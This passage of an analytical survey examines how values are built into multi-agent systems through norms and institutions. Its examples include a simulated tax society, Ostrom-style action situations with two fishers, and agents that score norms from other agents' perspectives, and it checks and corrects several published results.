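The norms contain twelve adjustable numbers: five tax rates, five shares, the probability of catching an evader and the size of the fine.

The next table shows the first round under the norms that Montes and Sierra's search produced for equality. It uses an agent with the average starting wealth in each segment and leaves out the evaders.

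| Segment | Wealth at start | Tax rate | Left after tax | Share of fund | Received | Wealth at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (poorest) | 10 | 20% | 8.0 | 20% | 15.2 | 23.2 |
| 2 | 30 | 29% | 21.3 | 22% | 16.7 | 38.0 |
| 3 | 50 | 26% | 37.0 | 19% | 14.5 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 70 | 35% | 45.5 | 26% | 19.8 | 65.3 |
| 5 (richest) | 90 | 27% | 65.7 | 13% | 9.9 | 75.6 |

The gap between the richest and poorest segments falls from 80 to about 52 in one round. After a full run of ten rounds, the agents' wealth is almost equal.

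### Searching for the best taxes

Twelve numbers have too many possible combinations to try them all, so Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It starts with 100 random tax codes and estimates the alignment of each from 500 simulated runs. It repeatedly draws two codes at random and keeps the better one as a parent. Pairs of parents produce new codes by blending their numbers, and the five best codes of each generation survive unchanged. One generation requires up to 500,000 simulated rounds, and the search can last for 500 generations.

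They ran it for equality, fairness and the two combined. The equality score is 1 minus twice the Gini index. The fairness score rises with the share of evaders who finish in the poorest segment, from −1 if none do to 1 if all do. The combined score is the product of the two.

| Goal | Tax rates, poorest to richest segment | Shares of the fund, poorest to richest | Chance of catching an evader | Fine | Alignment |
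|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 44% | 61% | 0.95 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% | 45% | 56% | 0.93 |
| Both | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59% | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10% | 31% | 77% | 0.66 |

Without any norms, the scores would be 0.34 for equality, −0.59 for fairness and −0.22 for both, so all three searches achieved large improvements.

Unexpectedly, the fairness norms impose a lower fine than the equality norms, with almost the same chance of catching an evader. Montes and Sierra explain that evaders who escape detection rise into the upper segments, so the norms tax those segments heavily and send much of the money to the middle, where most agents are honest. The poorest segment pays and receives almost nothing, so evaders who have fallen into it cannot rise out of it.

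Montes and Sierra call these norms optimal, but their search was set to stop once it found a tax code with an alignment above 0.9. The equality and fairness norms both passed this mark, so there may be better ones. The scores could not rise much further, but the individual numbers in the norms may not be meaningful. For example, the equality norms tax the fourth segment more heavily than the fifth, which may only reflect where the search stopped.

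### Crediting individual norms

A designer may want to know which of the four norms is responsible for a good score. Montes and Sierra answer this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's gains among its members. A norm's Shapley value is the change in the score when that norm is added, averaged over every order in which the norms could be added.

Suppose that catching evaders raises fairness by 0.2 on its own, fines alone achieve nothing because nobody has to pay them, and the two together raise fairness by 0.6. If catching comes first, it gets credit for 0.2 and fines for 0.4. If fines come first, they get 0 and catching gets 0.6. The Shapley values are the averages over these two orders, 0.4 for catching and 0.2 for fines, and they add up to the total gain.

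To calculate these values, Montes and Sierra need a baseline that represents the absence of each norm. They use tax rates of zero, equal shares of the fund, no chance of catching evaders and no fine. Under this baseline, nobody's wealth changes.

| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
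| Fines | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Nearly all the equality is attributed to the tax rates, and almost none to the sharing of the fund. In an earlier version of this work, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) conclude that inequality falls mainly when the society collects the taxes, before it pays the money back. The first round worked out above contradicts this. Across the five averages, the Gini index is 0.32 at the start, 0.31 after tax and 0.21 after the fund is paid out. Taxing everyone at similar rates leaves their relative wealth almost unchanged, and the payments then bring them closer together.

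The sharing norm gets little credit because the baseline that replaces it still gives every segment an equal share of the fund, which is close to what the equality norms give them anyway. If the baseline had been to keep the money, the sharing norm would have received much more credit. A low Shapley value therefore means a norm does little better than the chosen baseline. A designer who took it to mean the norm was unnecessary could abolish the payments that made the society more equal.

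A norm can also have a value of zero because large effects cancel out. The tax rates have a value of 0.00 for the combined goal, but their effect depends on when a society introduces them. Taxes can help if enforcement is already in place. If the society can't yet catch evaders, they receive payments without contributing and grow richer, which lowers the fairness score. Montes and Sierra show that a zero proves a norm irrelevant only if adding norms never lowers the score. They found that this condition holds for the equality norms but not for the other two sets.

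### Compatibility of values

The other tool measures how compatible several values are under one set of norms. Values are compatible to degree d if the norms have an alignment of at least d with each of them, so the highest such degree is the lowest of the individual alignment scores. Montes and Sierra also searched for the norms that maximize this lowest score.

| Norms chosen for | Equality | Fairness | Degree of compatibility |
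|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Both, multiplied together | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Highest compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Norms chosen for fairness also make the society reasonably equal, but norms chosen for equality score badly on fairness. Whether two values are compatible therefore depends on the norms in place, so a designer cannot conclude from one bad result that they always conflict.

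The 2021 paper goes further and says that pursuing equality is detrimental to fairness. But the equality norms raise the fairness score from −0.59, its value without any norms, to −0.28. In other words, the share of evaders who finish in the poorest segment rises from about 20 per cent to 36 per cent. The score stays negative only because the scale puts zero at 50 per cent. Montes and Sierra's measure of relative alignment, which subtracts the score of one set of norms from that of another, would have shown the improvement.

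The average also conceals that the highest-compatibility norms divide the society into two groups, one with wealth above 50 and one below, with all the evaders in the lower group. Equality scores 0.74 because wealth varies little within each group. Someone who thinks of equality as the absence of separate classes might prefer a more even spread of wealth with a lower score.

### Keeping the trade-offs open

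Multiplying two scores, or maximising the lower one, fixes the trade-off between them before the search begins. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) instead search for a range of good compromises. One set of norms dominates another if it is at least as good for every value and better for at least one. Their algorithms discard dominated sets and return the rest, known as the Pareto front.

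In the table above, for example, none of the four sets of norms dominates another, because any set with more equality has less fairness. Comparing them still helps with the choice. Moving from the highest-compatibility norms to the multiplied ones would lower equality by only 0.03 and raise fairness by 0.14, which many people would accept.

Riad and colleagues tested four algorithms on a version of the tax society. In one test, the goals were equality and fairness. In another, they added a goal for each of three segments: the richest wanted a large share of all wealth, the next richest wanted large gains, and the poorest wanted a low tax rate. No algorithm was best in both tests, so a designer would need to compare several. The agents then voted on which solution from the front to adopt.

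The chosen norms scored 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, which looks better than any compromise in the table. Riad and colleagues say that they improved on the earlier results, but the comparison is not like for like. Their norms catch 92 per cent of evaders, although their own description of the problem sets a limit of 50 per cent. The printed shares of the fund add up to 276 per cent instead of 100. The program may have rescaled the shares before paying them out, but that would not explain the catch rate.

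The vote also reflects the agents' values poorly. Each agent picks one of the norms at random and votes for the solution in which the relevant number is highest. As Riad and colleagues describe the rule, an agent that picks the tax norm votes for the highest tax on its own segment. In the test with five goals, the winning solution taxed the poorest segment at 71 per cent, the highest rate of all, although a low rate was the only thing that segment wanted. The Pareto front is still a useful way to present a choice, but voters in the final step need to judge the solutions by their own values.

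### What the fairness score leaves out

In all these results, fairness is the share of evaders who finish in the poorest segment. This does not measure how the norms affect honest agents. The poorest segment has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members are honest even when the fairness score is perfect.

The norms for the combined goal are especially hard on honest agents in the poorest segment. In the first round, an honest agent with that segment's average wealth goes from 10 to about 13. The average agent in the next segment goes from 30 to about 51, because that segment receives 28 per cent of the fund and the poorest receives 2 per cent. The low payments keep evaders poor, but also everyone else in the segment. Most people would call it unfair to keep honest people poor in order to stop a few cheats from escaping poverty.

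Montes and Sierra notice part of this problem. They report that the fairness norms impoverish many law-abiding agents, and they offer their tools as a way for designers to spot such results, revise their choices and rerun the search. A better f_v for fairness might compare each agent's payments with what it owed, or subtract points when law-abiding agents lose money. But the designer has to notice the harm first, and could not see it from the fairness score or the Shapley values. Montes and Sierra found it by looking at how the law-abiding agents fared.

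### If the agents adapt

In the simulation, evaders always try to evade and the others always pay, whatever the rates and fines, so fines can take money from evaders but cannot deter anyone. The authorities also know every agent's exact wealth and apply each rule without mistakes. Montes and Sierra made these simplifications to keep the example small. They say their method can include agents that make decisions, and they expect the best norms to depend on the kinds of agents in the society.

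The published tax rates show how large the difference could be. An evader who is caught never pays more than its total wealth, so if the chance of getting caught is 31 per cent, evading costs at most 31 per cent of that wealth on average, however high the fine. An agent that cared only about its average payment in that round would evade whenever its tax rate was above 31 per cent.

Under the norms for the combined goal, the chance of getting caught is 31 per cent and the four upper segments pay between 56 and 79 per cent in tax, so all 160 agents in those segments would save money by evading. Under the fairness norms, agents in the two richest segments would also save money by evading. The equality norms keep every tax rate below the chance of getting caught, so there the decision depends on the fine. Some agents would still pay because they were honest or afraid of losing everything. But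 if all 160 agents evaded under the combined-goal norms, at most a quarter of them could fit into the poorest segment, and the fairness score could not rise above −0.5, compared with 0.88 in the simulation with fixed behaviour.

A designer could put agents that respond to incentives into the simulation and search again. This works if the designer knows roughly how the agents reason, but the argument for rules began with a host that does not know this. The host could test each set of norms against several plausible populations of agents and choose a set that does reasonably well in all of them. That set would probably score lower in each population than the best norms for that population alone.

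Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, look for norms that agents have their own reasons to follow. In their simulations, successful norms spread through the population, unsuccessful ones die out, and the norms that remain are those it is rational to follow. They tested the approach on traffic, where drivers share an interest in avoiding collisions. Taxes are harder because each agent gains if the others pay and it does not. A designer could still use stability to reject any tax code under which honest agents would do better by cheating.

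Regimentation would stop open evasion, because a platform that handles all payments could deduct the tax before an agent receives its money. Agents might then adapt in other ways, for example by registering as several poorer agents to qualify for a lower rate. The host would have to close each loophole as it appeared.

This is a problem for norms calculated in advance. Montes and Sierra write in the 2021 paper that such norms cannot successfully regulate open systems, where the population changes while the system is running, and they describe their own method as working in advance. Yet open systems are the main reason they give for putting values in norms. They mention the alternative of running a program alongside the system to detect conflicts and update the norms. Such a program could easily detect a collision between two vehicles. A slow loss of equality or fairness is harder to detect,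 because the program would need access to everyone's wealth and enough time to separate the effect of a norm from chance. The host has one advantage over the makers of the agents, since it can change a tax rate for everyone at once without recalling any robots.

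## Values in institutions and organisations

Some researchers working at the system level design whole institutions, with roles, procedures, monitoring and a way to change the rules. They do this because a list of norms doesn't provide a way to notice that a norm is failing or give anyone the authority to change it. For example, the host of an open system needs both before it can replace a failing tax rate.

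Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, give the example of a government agency that uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. Engineers can test the algorithm against a measure of fairness, although several measures exist and they conflict. The same program could also treat claimants fairly in one agency and unfairly in another, depending on whether officials may depart from its advice, whether the agency puts more weight on catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether there is an independent appeal.

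The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities of fishers, farmers and loggers manage shared resources, identified eight design principles for institutions. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) lists them, including boundaries, monitoring, sanctions and conflict resolution. Many of them concern what a community does with its rules after agreeing on them.

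### Intended, embodied and realised values

In 2020, Van de Poel set out what it would mean for a whole AI system to have a value built into it. Traditional systems that combine technology and society have three kinds of parts: technical artefacts, people and institutions, by which he means the social rules people follow. AI systems add artificial agents and "technical norms", the rules in code that regulate those agents. The residential home has all five:

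| Part | Example in the home | How values enter |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artefact | The kitchen hatch | Through its design |
| Human agent | The dietitian | People hold values of their own and can question the system |
| Institution | The staff's duty to review prescriptions every month | Through rules that people expect one another to follow |
| Artificial agent | A care robot | Through its design, although later learning may undo it |
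| Technical norm | Code that decides which robot may collect a meal | Through the effects of running the code |

An institution works because people share expectations. A dietitian, for example, reviews prescriptions because it seems right or because colleagues would object if the reviews weren't done, but can always fail to do it. Robots cannot perceive a shared expectation, so designers have to translate it into code. Designers can in principle write a technical norm that no robot ever breaks, though they may prefer one that allows exceptions.

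Van de Poel then separates three things people may mean when they say a system has a value. An intended value is one its designers aimed at. An embodied value is one they aimed at and that the system, because of its design, promotes when used properly. A realised value is one the system promotes in practice. A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even if its designers intended it to, and a bread knife does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

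Suppose the home's committee wants the hatch to promote health. If the hatch blocks the wrong meals, health is intended but not embodied, and the committee needs a new design. If the hatch works but residents order pizza by phone, health is embodied but not realised, and the committee might do better to talk to the residents.

The account is less convincing for harm that nobody intended. A recommender system designed to serve its customers may push them into echo chambers, but because no one intended this, Van de Poel has to deny that the system embodies disrespect for truth. He replies that once such harm occurs systematically, the designers have a duty to redesign the system. This assigns responsibility sensibly, but it gives designers little reason to look for the harm beforehand.

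He also judges a rule by what happens when all the relevant agents follow it, so a tax code could embody equality even if every rich agent evaded it. An embodied value is evidence that a rule is well designed, but designers need separate evidence about whether agents follow it.

A system can embody a value even if only some of its parts were designed for it. Van de Poel concludes that it is sometimes better to embed values in technical norms than in the agents themselves, and suggests making some of those norms unchangeable.

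### Platforms that define the possible actions

Designers of online platforms have more control than most rule-makers over what people are able to do. In *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues study platforms where people and software agents interact only through the platform's interface, and give Uber and Amazon as examples. An online institution of this kind keeps one official state, such as a record of who holds which ticket. Only actions that the platform recognises can change this state, and only if they comply with its rules.

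The designer of a software environment decides which actions exist in it and what they do. If a ticketing platform has no action for transferring a ticket, a passenger can still promise a ticket to a friend, but the official record will not change. This is regimentation applied to a whole environment, but it only controls what people do through the interface. Two people can still agree on a bribe by telephone, even if the platform does not record it.

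Noriega and colleagues describe three instruments for building in a value: enabling or removing actions, regulating them with norms, and giving participants information that may influence their choices. In *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues show how a designer would choose among them, using an imaginary railway platform called Easyrider. Passengers there value flexibility, which the designers turn into platform rules as follows:

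1. **Interpretation.** They decide what flexibility aims at here, which is being able to buy a ticket at the last minute. They also list the means, which are later deadlines and ticket machines at stations.
2. **Representation.** The later deadline becomes a norm: passengers may buy and return tickets up to five minutes before departure. The machines add a new action, which needs norms of its own and perhaps devices for checking printed tickets.
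3. **Measurement.** They choose something observable, such as the number of tickets sold close to departure, and a threshold. Flexibility counts as satisfied when late purchases exceed 10 per cent of all sales.
4. **Aggregation.** They combine this result with those for other values, including the railway's wish to fill between 60 and 80 per cent of the seats in each carriage.
5. **Revision.** If someone is dissatisfied, they work backwards through the earlier steps until they find what to change.

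Because these steps are recorded, a critic can find exactly where they disagree, and the third step deserves criticism. Suppose Easyrider sells 1,000 tickets, 80 of them late. Late sales are then 8 per cent of the total, and the platform fails the flexibility test. If early sales drop from 920 to 700 because the website keeps failing, the same 80 tickets make up 10.3 per cent of sales and the platform passes, although no passenger has gained anything. The measure also ignores people who buy early but like knowing that they could have waited.

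Noriega and colleagues propose three tests that could expose such a result. Designers ask whether the instruments achieve the agreed goals, whether their side effects and costs are reasonable, and whether each group finds them acceptable by its own values. Easyrider would pass the first test in this example, but passengers who could not use the website would presumably object during the third. The method assumes that the groups can agree on goals and measures, and that what they care about is reflected in observable facts. Easyrider is an invented case, so it illustrates the method without testing either assumption.

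### Ethics as a property of the system

In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, Chopra and Singh (2018) say they think that research on machine ethics has spent too much effort on how a single agent should resolve a dilemma, and too little on the systems in which agents act. They discuss Jean Valjean, who steals bread to feed his sister's family in *Les Misérables*. They decline to judge him and instead fault the society that left him to choose between two wrongs, stealing and letting the family starve.

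They call a system ethical at a given time, relative to a set of values, if and only if its outcomes at that time align with those values. The same system can therefore be ethical by its own values and unethical by another system's, and it can become unethical without any change in its rules. Good outcomes count even if nobody planned them, whereas Van de Poel would not treat unplanned outcomes as evidence of an embodied value.

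Norms are the means of reaching good outcomes. For driverless cars, Chopra and Singh propose requiring manufacturers to install a device that safely disables a car after an hour's driving without a roadworthiness certificate. The owner has the power to override the device by declaring an emergency. The rule protects safety, and it assigns the exception to a named role, the owner, so nobody has to trust the car to judge whether there is an emergency.

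Governance, in their sense, means keeping values, norms and outcomes in line. It involves designing the norms, checking whether participants behaved as expected, and adapting the norms in response to what happened. They illustrate it with a case from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which a lender's algorithm never uses race but rejects creditworthy black applicants. A regulator calls the lender to account and may find that it broke no norm and was not negligent. The lender then escapes blame, but the regulator can still close the loophole and require lenders to report their outcomes every quarter.

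Being accountable is therefore different from being punished, and Chopra and Singh object to models that reduce accountability to a penalty. Suppose a nurse may not give a controlled drug without a prescription and will lose a bonus for doing so. If only the penalty matters, the nurse can give the drug, lose the bonus and owe no explanation. But if the nurse gives the drug because a patient is dying, the hospital should ask for an explanation and may end up praising the decision. A log of actions isn't enough to establish who is accountable either, because someone can get another person to act for them and still be accountable for the result.

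An account of why an agent broke a rule can show that the rule needs to change. The sanctions in a simulated tax society can't show this, because a fine has the same effect on an agent that cheats and one that breaks a bad rule for a good reason. Software can support parts of this work. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes InstAL, a language for specifying institutions so that a program can calculate, from a record of events, which permissions and obligations hold at each moment. A companion tool searches for rule changes that remove contradictions between norms, but people have to decide which of two conflicting norms serves their values better.

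### From rules to a predicted outcome

Chopra and Singh judge a system by its outcomes, so a designer who wants to choose rules in advance must predict the outcomes of those rules. Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework provides a structure for doing this. It centres on the action situation, in which participants with certain roles choose actions and jointly produce outcomes. The physical surroundings, the community's characteristics and the rules all shape this situation, but only the rules are easy to change in the short term.

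Montes, with Nardine Osman and Carles Sierra, turned the framework into software in 2022. Ostrom and Sue Crawford had already devised a grammar for analysing rules, and *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) refines it, for instance by separating the conditions that activate a rule from the limits on how to carry it out. But the original grammar was not meant for machines. The new Action Situation Language writes each rule in the form "if a condition holds, then a consequence follows, where certain constraints are met". It has four types of rule:

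- **Boundary rules** determine who takes part.
- **Position rules** assign roles.
- **Choice rules** determine which actions a role makes available.
- **Control rules** determine what the actions bring about, with probabilities where chance is involved.

Every rule also has a priority. Rules with priority 0 describe the situation before any regulation, and a higher-priority rule overrides lower-priority ones where they conflict. The designer can regiment a prohibition by adding a choice rule that removes the prohibited action, or enforce it through sanctions by adding a control rule that punishes violations with some probability. The community can compare the situation with and without a regulation by changing the highest priority the program takes into account.

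The program first applies the boundary and position rules. It then finds the actions available to each participant, works out the result of every combination of actions, and repeats this from each new state until the interaction ends. This produces a game tree, which shows all the ways events could unfold. After the designer assigns payoffs to the endings, the program works backwards from the last decisions to find an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant could do better by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium gives the probability of each ending, and the designer can score the endings by any value.

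These rules can create new roles and actions, whereas the computed tax codes only adjust numbers in fixed norms. The participants also respond to the rules.

### Two fishers and two fishing spots

The main example comes from Ostrom and her colleagues. Two fishers, Alice and Bob, each leave the shore for one of two fishing spots. If they choose different spots, they fish in peace. If they choose the same spot, each can stay or leave for the other one, and if both stay or both leave, they are still together and fight. The better spot is worth 10 and the other 5. Losing a fight reduces a fisher's payoff by 6, and moving between spots reduces it by 2. Alice is stronger and wins about 63 per cent of fights, while Bob has the faster boat and wins about 62 per cent of races.

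Montes and her co-authors compare three sets of rules:

| Rules | Predicted behaviour | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Both usually choose the better spot, and when they meet there, both usually stay | 51% |
| First to arrive keeps the spot | Both race to the better spot, and the loser moves to the other | 0 |
| First to announce keeps the spot | The announcer names the better spot and goes there, and the other fisher goes elsewhere | 0 |

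The announcement scheme needs several new rules. A position rule gives one fisher, chosen at random, the extra role of announcer. Choice rules let the announcer name a spot and keep everyone ashore until the announcement. A control rule ensures that an announcer who goes to the named spot always gets it. An announcer who goes elsewhere loses this protection and has to race, which creates an incentive to announce honestly.

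The published prediction for the default rules is wrong, though. If Alice and Bob meet at the better spot, their expected payoffs are:

| | Bob stays | Bob leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays** | They fight: Alice 4.1, Bob −0.1 | Alice 10, Bob 3 |
| **Alice leaves** | Alice 3, Bob 10 | They fight at the other spot: Alice −1.1, Bob −3.9 |

Alice does better by staying, whatever Bob does. Bob can work this out, so he leaves and gets 3 instead of −0.1. But in the published equilibrium, Bob always stays and Alice leaves 18 per cent of the time, and both could gain by changing their strategy. The program searches for equilibria numerically and may have stopped too early.

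The mistake carries over to the first decision. Alice knows that she will get the better spot even if Bob goes there too, so she heads for it. Bob expects 3 if he follows her and 5 if he goes straight to the other spot. They never meet, and nobody fights even without regulation. With these payoffs, the announcement rule cannot reduce violence, because there is none to reduce. What it changes is who gets the better spot:

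| Rules | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with the equilibrium corrected | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| First to arrive | 5.7 | 7.3 | 13 |
| First to announce, with equal chances of being announcer | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

By default the stronger fisher wins. Under the race rule the faster one usually wins, and under the announcement rule luck decides. The race also wastes 2 on a trip that the announcement rule avoids. The announcement rule is the best of the three for anyone who cares about equal chances, and a designer who only counted fights would miss this.

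If the fishers were equally strong, the original story would largely hold. In one equilibrium they would fight about 51 per cent of the time, although in others they would go to different spots and never fight. An announcement would help by settling who goes where.

### How far to trust the equilibrium

A small change in strength thus separates a peaceful fishery from a violent one, and when the fishers are equally strong, the theory does not determine which equilibrium they will reach. Real fishers may also misjudge their strength, act in anger or care about their reputation. Montes and her co-authors describe the rules separately from how participants decide, so a designer can replace the equilibrium with another model of those decisions. But choosing that model is hard for a host that cannot inspect the agents.

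Group size is a further obstacle. Ten agents with two options each have 1,024 combined moves in one round and over a billion possible sequences in three rounds. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) combines Ostrom's action situations with a method that simulates many different agents and then analyses equilibria. This method suits larger groups better, but its results depend on how well the simulated agents resemble real ones.

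The language also cannot model agents that enter, leave or change roles during an interaction, because the program reads boundary and position rules only once, before the interaction begins. It has no rules about who knows what, which makes it a poor tool for studying privacy.

The predictions are still useful because they can reveal a loophole or perverse incentive that nobody had noticed, and anyone can recalculate a game as small as the fishing example. But adopting a rule solely because one predicted equilibrium looks good would be unwise, especially when a trial with real participants is affordable.

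### Who enforces the rules, and who owns them

In the fishing example, the loser of a race always gives way. In another example, based on a game by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, a monitor chooses whether to punish defection. An agent can gain 3 by defecting, which makes each of the others lose 1. The monitor has a 60 per cent chance of noticing and can then make the defector lose 9, but loses 2 itself by doing so. It gains nothing from punishing, so it does not punish, and the agent defects.

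Montes and her co-authors then add a second monitor that watches the first and can punish neglect on the same terms. If the second monitor were sure to punish any neglect it noticed, the first would do its job, because neglecting it would save 2 but bring an expected loss of 5.4. But the second monitor has no reason to take on a loss either, so nothing changes. Another layer of supervision would face the same problem. An institution needs someone who gains from enforcing its rules or cares about them for other reasons.

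On a commercial platform, this is usually the owner, who also controls the rules. Noriega and colleagues want owners, engineers and users to take part in the design, and give users' values precedence when the group evaluates a running system. But the owner commissions the platform, decides when to release each version and "has the last word". People who live near the railway but do not use Easyrider are affected by it and have no part in the decisions.

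An owner who can build a value into every transaction can also easily remove it. If Easyrider's owner decided that late returns cost too much, one update would end them for every passenger. Users can leave, which restrains an owner with competitors more than a monopoly. A technical norm that nobody can change would give users more security but would also prevent them from correcting a mistake.

Owners sometimes give up control. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025) studies software projects that passed from their founders to their communities, and notes that Wikipedia made a similar transition from Jimmy Wales's leadership. These communities have more influence than most customers because they produce what they govern. For other platforms, the kind of accountability Chopra and Singh describe probably requires an outside body, like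 the regulator in the lending case, that can demand an explanation from the owner.

### Values that no rule captures

Even a fair owner with good rules will miss some of what people value. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (2023) describes Ostrom's "rules in use" as the dos and don'ts that people learn in practice, which may not be written down anywhere. For example, the welfare agency's manual might allow officials to overrule the algorithm, while every new official learns from colleagues never to do so. A model built from the manual would then predict fairer decisions than claimants receive.

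Designers can interview the officials and add the unwritten rule to the model, but reducing an institution to numbers can lose more than individual rules. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* scores an agent's action by how well it complies with each of Ostrom's eight principles, then subtracts a term for sanctions. But one of those principles, conflict resolution, describes a community, and it is unclear how a single action could comply with it. As printed, the sanction term is the same for every action, so it cannot deter any of them.

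Actions that no one has thought to regulate can threaten other values. In the driverless-car example, Chopra and Singh imagine a manufacturer that listens to passengers' conversations and uses them to target advertisements. This breaks none of the norms they list, although those norms include limits on sharing data and the passengers value their privacy. Those who govern the system can add a rule once somebody finds out, which may take years. Until then, privacy depends on whether the people and agents inside the system recognise what the existing rules were meant to protect.

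## Agents that evaluate and negotiate their own norms

A third group of designers wants the agents themselves to notice when the rules fail to protect a value, and to change those rules. Montes, Nardine Osman, Carles Sierra and Marija Slavkovik set out this position in 2023. In their proposal, people decide what each value means, and the agents use those meanings to judge, propose and agree on their own norms. They call an agent value-aware if it has an explicit representation of what a value means and can use that representation to interpret the state of the system.

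### From a value to an agreed norm

Suppose the robots in the residential home are considering a norm that the kitchen must prepare prescribed meals before all others. The proposal works as a loop:

1. A person grounds the value. For health, the goal might be that residents eat what their prescriptions recommend. Another robot's owner may ground health differently.
2. The norm makes some outcomes more likely than others, because it changes what each agent gains or loses by an action. The robot predicts these outcomes by formal reasoning or by simulation.
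3. The robot scores the outcomes against its goal. If the score is high, the norm is aligned with health as this robot understands it.
4. The robots settle on a set of norms by voting, exchanging arguments or bargaining.
5. The new norms change what happens in the home, and the robots can evaluate them again.

The human designer grounds the values and gives the agents the means to draft and assess norms, but does not write the norms. If a rule about missed meals is bad, a robot that can propose a better one may solve the problem for every robot, whereas a robot that can only disobey leaves the others bound by the rule. Montes and her co-authors accept that the agreed norms may still conflict with some members' values.

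### Scoring norms from someone else's position

An agent that judged proposals only by its own values would keep making offers that others refuse. In her thesis, Montes therefore combines three pieces of her earlier work: the outcome-based measure of alignment, the rule language from the fishing example, and the TomAbd agent, which can adopt another agent's beliefs. The resulting function calculates how well norms N serve a value v from a perspective P. If P is Alice, she uses her own view. If P is Alice and then Bob, she estimates Bob's view. P can also be longer, as in what Alice thinks Bob thinks Carol's view is.

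To estimate Bob's view of a proposal, Alice goes through these steps:

1. She adds the proposed norms to the default rules, which stay in force if the agents reach no agreement.
2. She builds the game tree, finds an equilibrium and works out the probability of each ending.
3. For each ending, she sets her own beliefs aside and adopts those she attributes to Bob.
4. She scores the ending with the grounding she thinks Bob uses, multiplies the score by the probability of the ending, and adds up the results.

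Bob's score can differ from Alice's because he grounds the value differently or because he has different information. Suppose Alice earns 10 and Bob earns 5. Alice grounds equality in the Gini index, which gives a score of 1 − 2 × 1/6 = 0.67. She believes Bob compares the lower income with the higher one, which gives 2 × 5/10 − 1 = 0. She also believes that when they fish in different places, Bob credits her with the full worth of her spot and overlooks what she paid to move there.

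The prediction in the second step doesn't change with the perspective. Alice uses her own account of everyone's payoffs and how everyone decides. Those payoffs are financial, so the agents' values don't affect what she expects them to do. She may believe Bob hates fighting, but she will still predict that he fights whenever it pays. Montes leaves the role of values in agents' decisions to future work.

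### Alice makes Bob an offer

Montes tests the function on the two fishers. The rules are the same as before, except that Alice always announces a spot. The agents care about five values. Equality has the two groundings just described. Alice measures achievement by her own catch, but she thinks Bob measures it by how much more he earns than she does. Both gain power by winning a fight or race. Benevolence requires that nobody fights or races, and conformity means keeping one's word about an announced spot. Each cell gives Alice's score first and then her estimate of Bob's.

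| Value | Default rules | First to arrive | Alice announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 / −0.51 | 0.76 / −0.15 | 0.84 / 0.00 |
| Achievement | 0.48 / 0.09 | 0.57 / 0.19 | 1.00 / −0.87 |
| Power | 0.13 / −0.13 | −0.24 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Benevolence | −0.02 / −0.02 | −1.00 / −1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Conformity | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Total | 1.09 / −0.57 | 0.09 / −0.73 | 3.84 / 0.13 |

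The announcement rule has the highest total for both, so Alice would propose it and expect Bob to agree. Her expectation depends heavily on the assumption that Bob weighs all five values equally. If he gives achievement more than about 1.7 times the weight of each of the other values, he will prefer the default rules.

The default column also relies on the faulty equilibrium from the fishing example. In the correct one, nobody fights, and both fishers catch exactly what they would catch if Alice announced. Recalculating the totals, and adding the earlier version of the rule in which the fishers draw lots for the role of announcer, gives a different picture:

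| Rules | Alice's total | Her estimate of Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Default, with the equilibrium corrected | 2.67 | 0.13 |
| Alice always announces | 3.67 | 0.13 |
| Equal chances of being announcer | 2.92 | 1.50 |

These totals use the printed formula for equality, which gives 0.67 where the thesis reports 0.84. Alice's proposal now offers Bob nothing he doesn't already have. Her gain comes entirely from conformity, since only an announcer can keep her word about a spot. Both would be better off drawing lots than following the default rules, so Bob has good reason to refuse her offer and suggest drawing lots instead.

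The function could score Bob's suggestion if someone wrote it down, but it cannot generate the suggestion itself. Montes did not build a procedure for making offers, responding to them or reaching agreement. She names negotiation as the function's main intended use and the most obvious next step.

### Values in decisions and in governance

Noriega and Plaza, in *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, also work at both levels, but they leave the rules to people. Designers build values into the decisions of artificial agents so that the agents choose well by their own standards. These values can take the form of automatic behaviour, learned behaviour or explicit reasoning. Designers also build values into governance, which must coordinate everyone in the system, including people and agents who don't share those values. Besides the three instruments already described for online platforms, governance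 can also use its own agents, such as inspectors that enforce the norms.

In one example, a city wants households to use less water. It translates sustainability into a target for average water use per person, and pursues that target whether or not a particular household values sustainability. The city might set standards for new homes, subsidise water-saving devices in old ones and run a publicity campaign. In the simulation, a household acts on such a policy only if it has the opportunity, the ability and the motivation. A household that values sustainability might install a device after seeing the campaign, while another might need the subsidy.

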